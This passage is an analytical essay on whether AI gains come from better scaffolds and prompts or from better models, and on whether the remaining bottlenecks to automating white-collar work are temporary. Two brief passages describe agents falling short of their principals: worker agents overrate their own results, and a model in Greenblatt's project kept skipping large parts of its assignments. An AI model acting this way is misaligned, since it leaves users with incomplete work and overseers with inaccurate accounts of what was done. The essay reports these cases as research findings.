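Aschenbrenner attributes the progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 to more computing power, more efficient training and "unhobbling", which means letting a model use ability it already has. In his first example, early language models had to answer hard mathematics problems immediately. Prompting them to work step by step improved their results as much as training them with over ten times the computing power would have. Tools, longer contexts and scaffolds also count as unhobbling. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, but 14 to 23 percent in the scaffold of an agent called Devin.

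He calls unhobbling the hardest of these sources to measure, and estimates that its effect is roughly as large as that of growth in computing power. So even he doesn't say that most progress came from using existing ability better.

His list also includes a good deal of training. In METR's tests, which he cites, GPT-4 completed 5 percent of a set of agent tasks after pre-training alone, 20 percent after the further training OpenAI gave it before release, and nearly 40 percent with better training, tools and scaffolding. At least 15 points of that gain of nearly 35 therefore came from changing the model's weights.

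People have long argued over whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only draws it out. In the 2025 interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel tells Douglas and Bricken about research from Tsinghua University in which a model without reinforcement learning, given enough tries, could answer questions as well as one trained with it. If a model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, it has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, so in one sense it already has the ability. But a client who orders one report can't use that ability unless something picks out a good attempt from the hundred.

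Douglas replied that the Tsinghua researchers had probably used little reinforcement learning, and that game-playing systems had gone beyond human knowledge through reinforcement learning alone. He treats the computing power used in a stage of training as a fair guide to how much new ability that stage adds. By that measure, "unhobbling" is becoming a less accurate name for later training, because developers keep using more computing power for it. Douglas noted that OpenAI used ten times as much computing power for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

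A cleaner test leaves training out and asks how much a fixed model gains from a better scaffold or prompt.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Most leaderboards can't show whether progress comes from better models or from better use of existing ones. If a company releases a new model in a new scaffold, the score reflects both. In published results for coding agents, *Model or Scaffold?* found 93 models that appeared in only one scaffold and 39 scaffolds that appeared with only one model. Separating the effects of model and scaffold requires models that ran in several scaffolds and scaffolds that ran several models, and there were only ten of each.

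*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) uses a statistical method that usually takes this form:

log(P / (1 − P)) = m + s + c − d

Here P is the chance that an agent solves a task, m is the model's ability, s is what the scaffold adds, c is how well the model and scaffold suit each other, and d is the task's difficulty. Models accounted for 81 percent of the variance in agents' ability, scaffolds for 14 percent, and particular pairings of the two for 5 percent.

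These shares make scaffolds look less important than they are, because variance squares the differences. Before squaring, a typical difference between models was about 2.5 times a typical difference between scaffolds. If the formula above applies and an average agent solves a task half the time, a model one standard deviation better would raise the chance of success to 91 percent, and a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise it to 72 percent. The estimates are also rough because there were so few models and scaffolds. The scaffold's share could be as low as 2 percent or as high as 39 percent.

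Other comparisons give a similar ratio. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) cites results from the Agents' Last Exam test, where one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds, and the scores of twelve models in one scaffold spanned 16.8 points. A range usually widens as more scores are included, and correcting for this reduces the ratio from 3.4 to about 2.4 if the scores follow a bell curve. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers many benchmarks and finds a range across eight models that is 5.2 times the range across four scaffolds, or about 3.8 times after the same correction.

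The most lopsided result comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). Over more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variance in success and the scaffold for 1.5 percent. But the three models included one from August 2024 and one from September 2025, while both scaffolds were simple and common. A study that compares very different models in rather similar scaffolds is bound to find that the model matters more.

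In a more informative experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of an earlier successful attempt, which is about as much help as any scaffold could provide. In routine workflows such as building a prediction model, the first one or two steps were enough to improve the results. When agents had to identify an unknown substance, they improved only after receiving almost the whole solution. Scaffolds can't easily supply the reasoning that links evidence to a conclusion, though they can prompt a model to take the next step.

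### Why some studies find large scaffold effects

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects evidence that the scaffold, or harness, around a model can substantially change its score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. On another software test, a single model's score could vary by nearly 48 points. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied a leaderboard that records both accuracy and cost, and concluded that in some cases it makes nearly as much sense to ask which scaffold someone is using as which model.

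Part of the disagreement is about timescale. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models, but a change of scaffold can easily have a larger effect. It is much less likely to outweigh the gains from several generations of models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent on the same kind of coding task, depending on its scaffold. Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2 percent, about 20 points above the older model's best result, in a scaffold with which the older model scored only 49.0.

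The gain from a scaffold also depends on what the user had before. Devin's scaffold multiplied GPT-4's score at least sevenfold because GPT-4 had previously had almost no scaffold. Replacing one good scaffold with another adds much less. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a test of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, all with the same model. The score didn't improve significantly, and token use nearly doubled.

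*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent change in what AI could do for people came from Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, rather than from better models. It says METR's time horizons missed this change because METR runs models in its own scaffolds. But METR's earlier test, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), found that neither product beat METR's default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. That answers the complaint about METR's measurements. The critic could still be right about ordinary users, because METR already had good scaffolds and a programmer who had been copying code out of a chat window had none.

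Weaker models also seem to gain more from scaffolds. In *HarnessX* (2026), one model repeatedly rewrote the scaffolds of others, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test improved. On one test, a small model gained 44 percent, while the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11 percent. Some of the difference arises because strong models have less room to improve on an easy test. Developers also train new models to do things that once required a scaffold, such as reasoning in steps, so an improvement that starts in the scaffold can end up in the model.

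Some ability remains unused even in good scaffolds. *ReCreate* (2026) ran the same model in several scaffolds. Together they solved 184 software issues, but the best one solved only 147, so the model solved 37 issues in other scaffolds that it missed in the best one. Part of this gap is probably luck. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving an issue in any scaffold, at least one of four scaffolds will solve it 94 percent of the time, even though none is better than the others. To use the rest, a firm would have to know in advance which scaffold suits which job. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific work and found that neither scaffold was consistently better.

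Scaffolds may affect cost more than success rate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites three commercial scaffolds whose scores differed by at most 8 points, but whose token use per solved task differed by a factor of 40. A cheaper run can make a task worth delegating even if the agent succeeds no more often.

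### A checklist for GPT-5

Patwardhan and colleagues tried better instructions on the professional tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test. Many of GPT-5's failures there were obvious formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a general prompt that told the model to convert every page and slide into an image, look for text that was cut off or overlapping, compare the files with the request, and repeat these checks after any correction. The prompt also banned one type of hyphen.

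The black squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate against human experts rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers credit the prompt, though they also improved the scaffold in the same experiments, partly by having GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts.

For comparison, OpenAI's models won the following shares of their contests with experts under the usual set-up:

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
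| GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% |
| o3 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% |

The prompt improved results more than the step from o3 to GPT-5 did, but less than a fifth as much as the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Somebody can write a prompt like this in a few days, so the gain was large for the effort. Another prompt would probably add less, since this one had already fixed the most obvious faults.

Instructions also have limits. With the prompt, GPT-5 looked at images of its own work 97 percent of the time, up from 15 percent, but the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell only from 86 to 64 percent. GPT-5 could already look at its slides without the prompt. In most cases, though, it failed to notice the errors or failed to fix them even after looking, and a more forceful prompt wouldn't have helped much with that.

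### A worker and a critic

Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent, and most of that difference, though perhaps not all, is due to the model. Both used the same kind of scaffold, Claude Code with an added tool for looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Only the budgets differed, at $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety set these limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them, and Fable 5 costs more per token, so the larger budget didn't pay for three times as much work. It may still have paid for some extra revisions, and the Center hasn't yet studied how scores change with spending.

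In what the Center calls a "worker-critic loop", an agent keeps revising its work until an AI critic approves it or the money runs out. The Center found this especially useful. Worker agents tend to overrate their own results, so the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief, as a demanding client would.

A simple calculation shows what the loop depends on. Suppose each draft has a chance p of being acceptable, whatever came before it, and the critic rejects a bad draft with probability d and never rejects a good one. If the money lasts, the share of projects that end up acceptable is

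p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If 10 percent of drafts are good, a critic that catches half of the bad ones raises the share of good drafts among those left to 18 percent. One that catches 80 percent raises it to 36 percent. A critic that catches nothing leaves it at 10 percent, however large the budget. The critic is also a model, so the same loop will help a model more if it is better at finding faults. Part of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 could therefore come from better criticism rather than better drafts.

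The best score rose by 13.3 points between October 2025 and July 2026, but this longer trend is hard to interpret because the Center gives no figure for what the loop added. A little over half of the gain is the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which ran with nearly the same set-up. That difference is a smaller share of the rise in relative terms, since Fable 5 scored 1.9 times as high as Opus 4.8, which had scored 3.3 times as high as the best system of October 2025. The 3.3-fold rise combines the effects of newer models, more software, larger budgets and the critic.

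Opus 4.6 scored 4.17 percent earlier in the year in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. The Center's update doesn't include a run of Opus 4.6 in the July set-up, so it doesn't show how much of Opus 4.8's doubled score came from the scaffold.

### Unused ability on very large projects

The best case for hidden ability comes from jobs much larger than those in the usual tests. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt describes software he wrote to direct AI agents over long projects. He gave it two programming jobs that would take a person three to thirty years. After an hour or two of written guidance and some later nudges, the agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on them. The code was poor, but one program nearly matched a commercial product in some respects.

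The method relies on checks that are quick to run. An agent first writes a large set of tests, then spends a great deal of effort changing the program until it passes them. When the agent makes a bad decision, a test usually fails and the agent can try again. In March 2026, Greenblatt thought that public models in a good scaffold had a 50 percent time horizon of between one month and several years on such tasks, if the tasks needed few new ideas. That was around twenty times their horizon on METR's tasks. He had expected a ratio of about four.

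Greenblatt thinks most of the twentyfold difference comes from the tasks being easy to check, so he doesn't treat it as a measure of unused ability. On METR's tasks, he thinks the models' own limits hold them back. He says he has raised his estimate of how much more models could do on very large tasks with better scaffolds, but he doesn't give a number. In his view, scaffolds start to matter a lot when a job would fill at least a third of the model's context, and they will matter more for the next generation of models.

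He saw a similar pattern when he tried to automate safety research. At first, Opus 4.5 kept skipping large parts of its assignments, and he largely fixed this with better prompts and scaffolding. The biggest remaining problem was poor taste. He believes taste improves more slowly than other abilities and depends heavily on pre-training. Similarly, a better scaffold could make the consultancy's agent finish the Polish report, but it probably wouldn't improve the agent's choice of findings.

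The evidence supports a modest version of unhobbling. Scaffolds and prompts get more out of existing models, especially for people who had no scaffold before and on large jobs whose results are easy to check. When researchers have varied these as well as the model, changing the model has usually made more difference. Aschenbrenner expected that better access to computers, longer thinking and a proper introduction to the company would turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues. Epoch AI gave models much of this in its October trial but would not have accepted any of their work without changes.

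### What OpenAI's heavy users show

Firms and individuals could also be failing to use ability that a good scaffold already makes available. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published the same month, defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Almost all of OpenAI's figures measure use rather than value.

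OpenAI measures use by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay for the same plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. So, roughly speaking, heavy users send a bit more than twice as many messages and also ask harder questions. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber.

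This sort of gap would exist even if everybody used ChatGPT perfectly. An analyst who builds forecasts needs far more reasoning than a colleague who uses the same subscription to translate emails, and the colleague would gain nothing from using seven times as many tokens. Heavy users also differ from others in their jobs, their interest in the technology and how much of their work they do at a computer, so we can't tell from their results what an ordinary user would gain by copying them.

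In OpenAI's comparison of countries, Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI acknowledges that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it may be unusually keen users. The ranking probably reflects who subscribes at least as much as how skilfully people in each country use AI.

*AI for self empowerment* goes further and says that power users can produce more economically valuable work by using AI more comprehensively. The support for this is thin. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but those people may have had more work that suited AI. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI treats heavy use of reasoning as productivity and never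 mentions that it would benefit from more use.

OpenAI's commercial interest is plain, although it isn't as simple as selling more tokens. A Plus subscriber who uses seven times as much still pays $20. OpenAI has more to gain from contracts with companies and governments. *Ending the Capability Overhang* describes its partnerships with eleven countries and offers new programmes for others. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the part of OpenAI that arranges those partnerships. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), he warned governments that they risked falling behind in ways that would be hard to reverse.

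OpenAI's figures on unused features are more persuasive. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 19 percent had never used data analysis, 14 percent had never used reasoning and 12 percent had never used search. Some of them must have had a use for these features. The law firm assistant's prompts produced better letters than his colleagues' did, which also suggests that skill varies among people who do the same job with the same tool. OpenAI's averages can't show that variation.

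How much ability goes unused also depends on how much the models can do. OpenAI points to GDPval, where GPT-5.2 did about 70 percent of the tasks at an expert's level. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model completed 2.5 percent of the projects. If its success rate on a firm's real work is closer to the first figure, the staff are leaving a great deal of ability unused, but if it is closer to the second, they may have good reasons to ignore ChatGPT.

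A better study would take ordinary users with similar jobs, teach a random half of them what heavy users do, and count how much more accepted work that half produced. Without such a study, it is reasonable to think that many people and firms leave useful ability unused, both because they lack skill and because of the practical obstacles that slow deployment. Nobody has shown that closing this gap would add more than the next model will. OpenAI doesn't seem to be relying on that, since Friar's OpenAI essay *The Work Now Within Reach* promotes GPT-6 Astra as a major step forward in capability.

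### Enough data for every job

Douglas and Bricken considered, in the interview with Patel, what would happen if research on AI methods stopped. Bricken said white-collar work was so valuable, and data on it so easy to collect, that they would still expect it to be automated within five years, even if people had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that the current algorithms were sufficient, given enough of the right kinds of data.

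The economics favor buying data to automate individual occupations. Workers in the 44 American occupations in GDPval earn $3 trillion a year, or about $68 billion per occupation on average. If a billion dollars bought enough data to automate an average occupation, the data would cost less than 2 percent of what its workers earn in a year.

When Patel asked what they had in mind, Douglas talked about pre-training a model on the screens of everyone in America, then using reinforcement learning with rewards that are easy to judge even after a long task, such as whether a website works and whether people like it. This plan would use existing methods to build new models. The model that would do the accountant's job doesn't exist yet, and no scaffold or training course would turn a present model into it, so the plan isn't evidence of a capability overhang, although people sometimes cite it as such.

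This view has some support as a claim about methods. Programming has plentiful data and automatic tests, and agents have improved there about as quickly as Douglas predicted in the interview, when he said that within a year they would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer. The view is much less certain for work without a clear reward. A recording of a consultant's screen would show which five findings she chose for the Polish report, but not whether they were the right ones or what the finance director had told her at lunch.

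Patel (2025) rejected the claim in his essay on learning at work. He thought that if progress stopped, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. He argued that more data alone wouldn't change that figure much, because models still couldn't learn an employer's preferences over time. For example, Claude Opus 4 could technically tidy up podcast transcripts, but he still hired a person to do it. Greenblatt, who disputed other parts of the essay, also doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

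The 25 percent is Patel's guess about the models of June 2025. He offered it as a sceptical figure, but it leaves room for a large amount of unused ability. Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years. If the 2025 models could eventually have replaced even a tenth of white-collar employment, firms had barely begun to use them.

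## Are the remaining bottlenecks temporary?

Patel has grown less sceptical since he made that guess. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he expected superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) to arrive by 2030. Other forecasters also moved their forecasts earlier that month, though many sceptics did not.

Few people on either side think the bottlenecks will last forever. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change, yet Narayanan told a machine learning conference in July 2026 that "we will definitely get there", probably over a couple of decades. The dispute is mostly about whether the bottlenecks will last two years or twenty. The consultancy should think hard before hiring another trainee if they will last two years, but if they will last twenty, it needs trainees now to become the partners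 who sign the reports.

People who expect the remaining bottlenecks to be resolved sooner usually rely on four premises. First, earlier limits were overcome, often soon after experts had called them serious. Second, companies will spend heavily to remove any remaining limit because doing so would bring in so much revenue. Third, AI is speeding up AI research, so later limits should fall faster than earlier ones. Fourth, a system able to work as a remote employee would need little special integration, so it would also avoid many deployment barriers.

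### Which limits have fallen since 2025

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, published a list of things that AI could not yet do well enough to automate most cognitive work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* makes a fair test of the first premise because it named the limits in advance and suggested what progress on each would look like. AISI mostly interviewed experts who think that scaling up language models will be enough, so even people who expected fast progress took these limits seriously. Its summary covers six:

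| Limit | Sign of progress that AISI suggested | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Longer tasks on METR's tests, and in fields beyond software | Far ahead of AISI's projection, mainly in software |
| Original insight | Confirmed AI hypotheses, papers in top journals | Largely overcome in mathematics, doubtful elsewhere |
| Hard-to-verify tasks | Wins in contests with human judges, such as essay prizes | Improving, but below people |
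| Messy settings | Better results in field tests such as Anthropic's shop | Improving, but below an employee's standard |
| Reliability | Fewer errors and false claims | Small gains |
| Adaptability | Models that adjust their own weights at work | Mostly workarounds |

Of the bottlenecks, AI's difficulty with long tasks has shrunk fastest. AISI thought people still had the advantage on anything longer than a few hours. Using METR's trend at the time, in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months, it projected that AI would have an even chance of completing month-long software tasks by 2030. METR published new measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person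 about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is a little over two doublings away, so on that trend AI would be able to finish month-long tasks in mid-2027.

These figures are for a success rate of about 50 percent. In his post for Redwood Research in early 2026, Greenblatt expected that by the end of the year agents would have an even chance of completing some software jobs that take a person years or decades, provided the jobs were easy to check and needed few new ideas. At 90 percent reliability, he expected a horizon of only hours or days. He explained the long horizon by arguing that an agent that keeps noticing and fixing its own mistakes can continue almost indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The agent needs tests that reveal its mistakes, and the consultancy has none for a forecast about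 Polish bakeries.

Most of AISI's experts agreed that AI had produced little original insight of scientific value, but results in mathematics have since made that judgement out of date. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026. Formal validation of that result could take several years, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

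Then in November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their definitions differ only in some plus and minus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a modest number of additions and multiplications, but the proofs establish that no comparably small number is enough for the permanent.

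AISI complained that earlier AI research recycled existing ideas, and it would be hard to say that of this work. But mathematics helps a model in ways that market research doesn't. A proof checker can confirm every step, so a model can try many approaches and discard the failures. People had also chosen the problem and knew it was important. The research agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had a question too, but they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and both of their papers were clear rejections.

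METR's November tests showed the same division. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two results for work that is hard to check. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation that specialists would use is a demanding standard, which many competent researchers from other fields might also fail to meet. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

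AI models still struggle in messy settings. Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and the two that score highest on its general index of AI capabilities were among those that failed. But the best models now ask for missing information far more successfully than those of April 2026 did, and better records and procedures helped Anthropic's shop recover. Neither improvement comes close to producing an agent that could work unsupervised in an office.

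Reliability has improved less than accuracy. Narayanan's group at Princeton tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The group counted an agent as reliable if it gave consistent results, kept working despite small changes in its surroundings, could detect whether it had succeeded, and failed in ways people could undo.

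Consistency matters because the same accuracy score can describe very different agents. One agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, so a firm could give it only those. Another might have a 30 percent chance of failing each time it attempts any task. If each task comes up five times a week, the first agent would do 70 percent of the tasks without a failure that week, and the second only about 17 percent. Someone would have to check everything the second agent did.

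Adaptability, the last of AISI's limits, has probably changed the least. Agents used at work still rely on notes, search and long contexts for most of their memory. Narayanan reviewed the research on continual learning and found that most of it is about keeping models from losing old skills as they learn new ones. Much less of it is about making them better with experience, which is what Patel wanted from his podcast assistant.

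The first premise holds best where a computer can check the work. But a year is too short a trial to show that the other limits will last.

### What money can buy

Cost is a poor reason to think that AI developers will never train a model on consultants' taste. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. If experts charged $150 an hour and spent an hour judging each market report, a hundred thousand judgements would cost $15 million, or 0.015 percent of a year's revenue at that rate.

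Spending does less to supply the other things that training needs. The consultants would still disagree with one another, and nobody can find out this year how the Polish market will look in 2030, however much they spend. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues), the full report behind AISI's list, attributes much of the progress so far to more computing power and says it is uncertain how far future progress will require new research ideas. A company can order chips with some confidence about what it will get. If continual learning needs an idea nobody has had yet, more money makes finding it more likely but doesn't determine when that will happen.

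Some obstacles are also hard for AI companies to remove by spending money. They can lobby for a change in audit law, but they can't guarantee one, and auditors who oppose the change have money to lobby against it.

### How much faster AI research has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. A METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice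 as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models have been improving on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

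*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding about bottlenecks, but outsiders can't examine it because, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

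METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each researcher to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this more convincing than a survey, but a script's running time is among the easiest research results to check, so the finding may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

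Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023. A separate trend for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, best explained the pattern. These models were improving two to three times as fast as others. So at least some of the acceleration came from people inventing a new way to build models. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI helped start the speed-up in late 2025, even if AI now sustains most of it.

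Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, so if methods used to supply a share s of it and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total means that methods must improve faster by a factor of

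(1 + s) / s

That is 3 if methods supplied half of the progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery follows the square root of their product:

discovery ∝ √(labour × experiments)

Without extra experiments, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then adjusts upwards to roughly ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She is quite uncertain about this estimate. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

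Her calculation supports the third premise, but computing power is a bottleneck in her model, so progress only doubles when researchers get ten times as much done. AI research is also a favourable case for automation. Greenblatt listed the parts of it that are easy to check, such as writing faster versions of a known experiment or building internal tools. He expected that AI excelling at those alone would bring a moderate speed-up before the companies ran into another limit, such as deciding which expensive experiments to run.

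Faster progress matters for the Polish report only if it extends to taste. Greenblatt thinks that pre-training, which taste largely depends on, improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If everything speeds up together, a six-year wait for better taste becomes a three-year wait. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so we can't use it to confirm that taste is also improving faster.

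### The remote employee

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* contains the usual version of the fourth premise. He predicted that by around 2027 AI would resemble a "drop-in remote worker" that could use ordinary software, message colleagues and work independently for weeks to finish a project. He argued that fitting chatbots into a company's procedures takes a lot of tedious work, and that the remote worker would need much less. He thought it might arrive before firms had finished integrating the weaker systems, in which case AI's economic effect would come in a jump.

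If he is right, today's slow adoption is a poor guide to how firms would adopt a much better system. The consultancy might spend 80 hours connecting an agent to the oven maker's sales system, but it could avoid most of that work if the agent could read the same screens as the staff. The agent would still need an account and an introduction, as any new analyst would.

But a new analyst faces obstacles too. She has to learn which distributor list is wrong, and her employer trusts her with confidential files partly because it can dismiss or sue her. The consultancy's licence for the trade database would still forbid automated access, even if the agent used a mouse as a person does. Nor has anyone tested the premise properly, since the agents in Epoch AI's October trial had accounts and a newcomer's context but failed at the work itself. AISI also warns that AI with the necessary abilities may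 exist for a considerable time before widespread automation happens.

### Institutions that change at human speed

Narayanan dislikes the phrase "drop-in" because factory owners tried to use electric motors as drop-in replacements and gained little. He and Kapoor describe four stages in how a technology comes to affect the economy: methods improve, companies build products from them, early adopters try the products, and organisations, skills and laws adapt. The last stage is the slowest. Narayanan thinks it takes decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering, where coding agents are widely used.

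He divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes maintaining the program and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. AI has reduced the time spent writing code, but he estimates that this was only about a third of the job. By Amdahl's law, even if that third took no time, the whole job would be at most 1.5 times as fast. He argues that the other two parts are growing, because making code easier to produce leads to more decisions about what to build and more software to maintain.

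One reply is that these boundaries can move. Better questions help an agent decide, and better tests help it deliver. If AI took over half of the deciding and delivering as well, two-thirds of the original job would be automated and the ceiling would rise to 3. Narayanan is right that people still do this work, but that doesn't show they will keep doing it for decades.

He also relies on employment figures. The number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted their near-disappearance a decade ago, and the number of translators has stayed roughly stable although machine translation came close to human quality years ago. These figures are good reasons to distrust forecasts of mass unemployment, but they are weaker evidence about bottlenecks, because employment also depends on demand. For example, AI could do nine-tenths of the work on each translation without reducing the number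 of translators, if customers ordered ten times as many translations.

Narayanan's more important claim is that the obstacles lie downstream of the models. Somebody has to connect the systems, make a profession's tacit knowledge available and change the regulations, and no laboratory can do these things by releasing a new model. Unlike many sceptics, he concludes that present models are already good enough to transform the economy eventually. He therefore agrees with people who see a large capability overhang, but he denies that it can be closed quickly.

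People who expect the bottlenecks to be short-lived reply that sufficiently capable AI could do much of the adapting, since redesigning procedures, writing connecting software and training staff are also knowledge work. That would help where adaptation is slow because it takes a lot of work, but less where the delay comes from waiting for events or for other people's consent. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where a clinical trial can need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. For similar reasons, he argues that AI capable of building its own successor would not automatically transform the economy.

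### Whether the hardest limits are left

The remaining bottlenecks, such as taste, reliability and learning on the job, have resisted the methods that removed others, which is a reason to expect them to take longer to overcome. In early 2026, Greenblatt thought that, at the rate of progress at the time, AI was at least several years away from using expensive experiments as effectively as top human researchers.

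Mathematics is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. Todd admits that he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas, and that he gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium-style problem by the end of 2027. An obstacle can look deep mainly because nobody has yet found an easy way to train AI to overcome it. Still, developers already had an easy way to check proofs, and no similar way to check advice to an oven maker is in sight.

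Removing one bottleneck also exposes another. Narayanan sees effort moving from building things to evaluating them, much as engines turned sailors from rowers into navigators. But this pattern is about as consistent with a short wait for automation as with a long one. If each new bottleneck is smaller than the last, or is removed sooner, the human share of the work keeps shrinking. In the weak-link models, output can keep rising because that share shrinks.

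Some steps need a human for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. A bank may want an auditor it can sue, and a law may require a judge to be a person. Narayanan argues that human understanding is part of the purpose of science, so a proof that nobody understands leaves part of the job undone. He calls automated peer review a trap because it would give AI control over the direction of research. He also thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian, even if the AI is well behaved.

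Voters and clients might stop requiring a human step if AI advisers had a long record of being right, but they may also choose to keep it. Market reports have little such protection from automation, since most clients care far more about whether the forecast is right than about who made it. But the work of judges and auditors could remain only partly automated even after every technical limit is gone.

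### How earlier forecasts did

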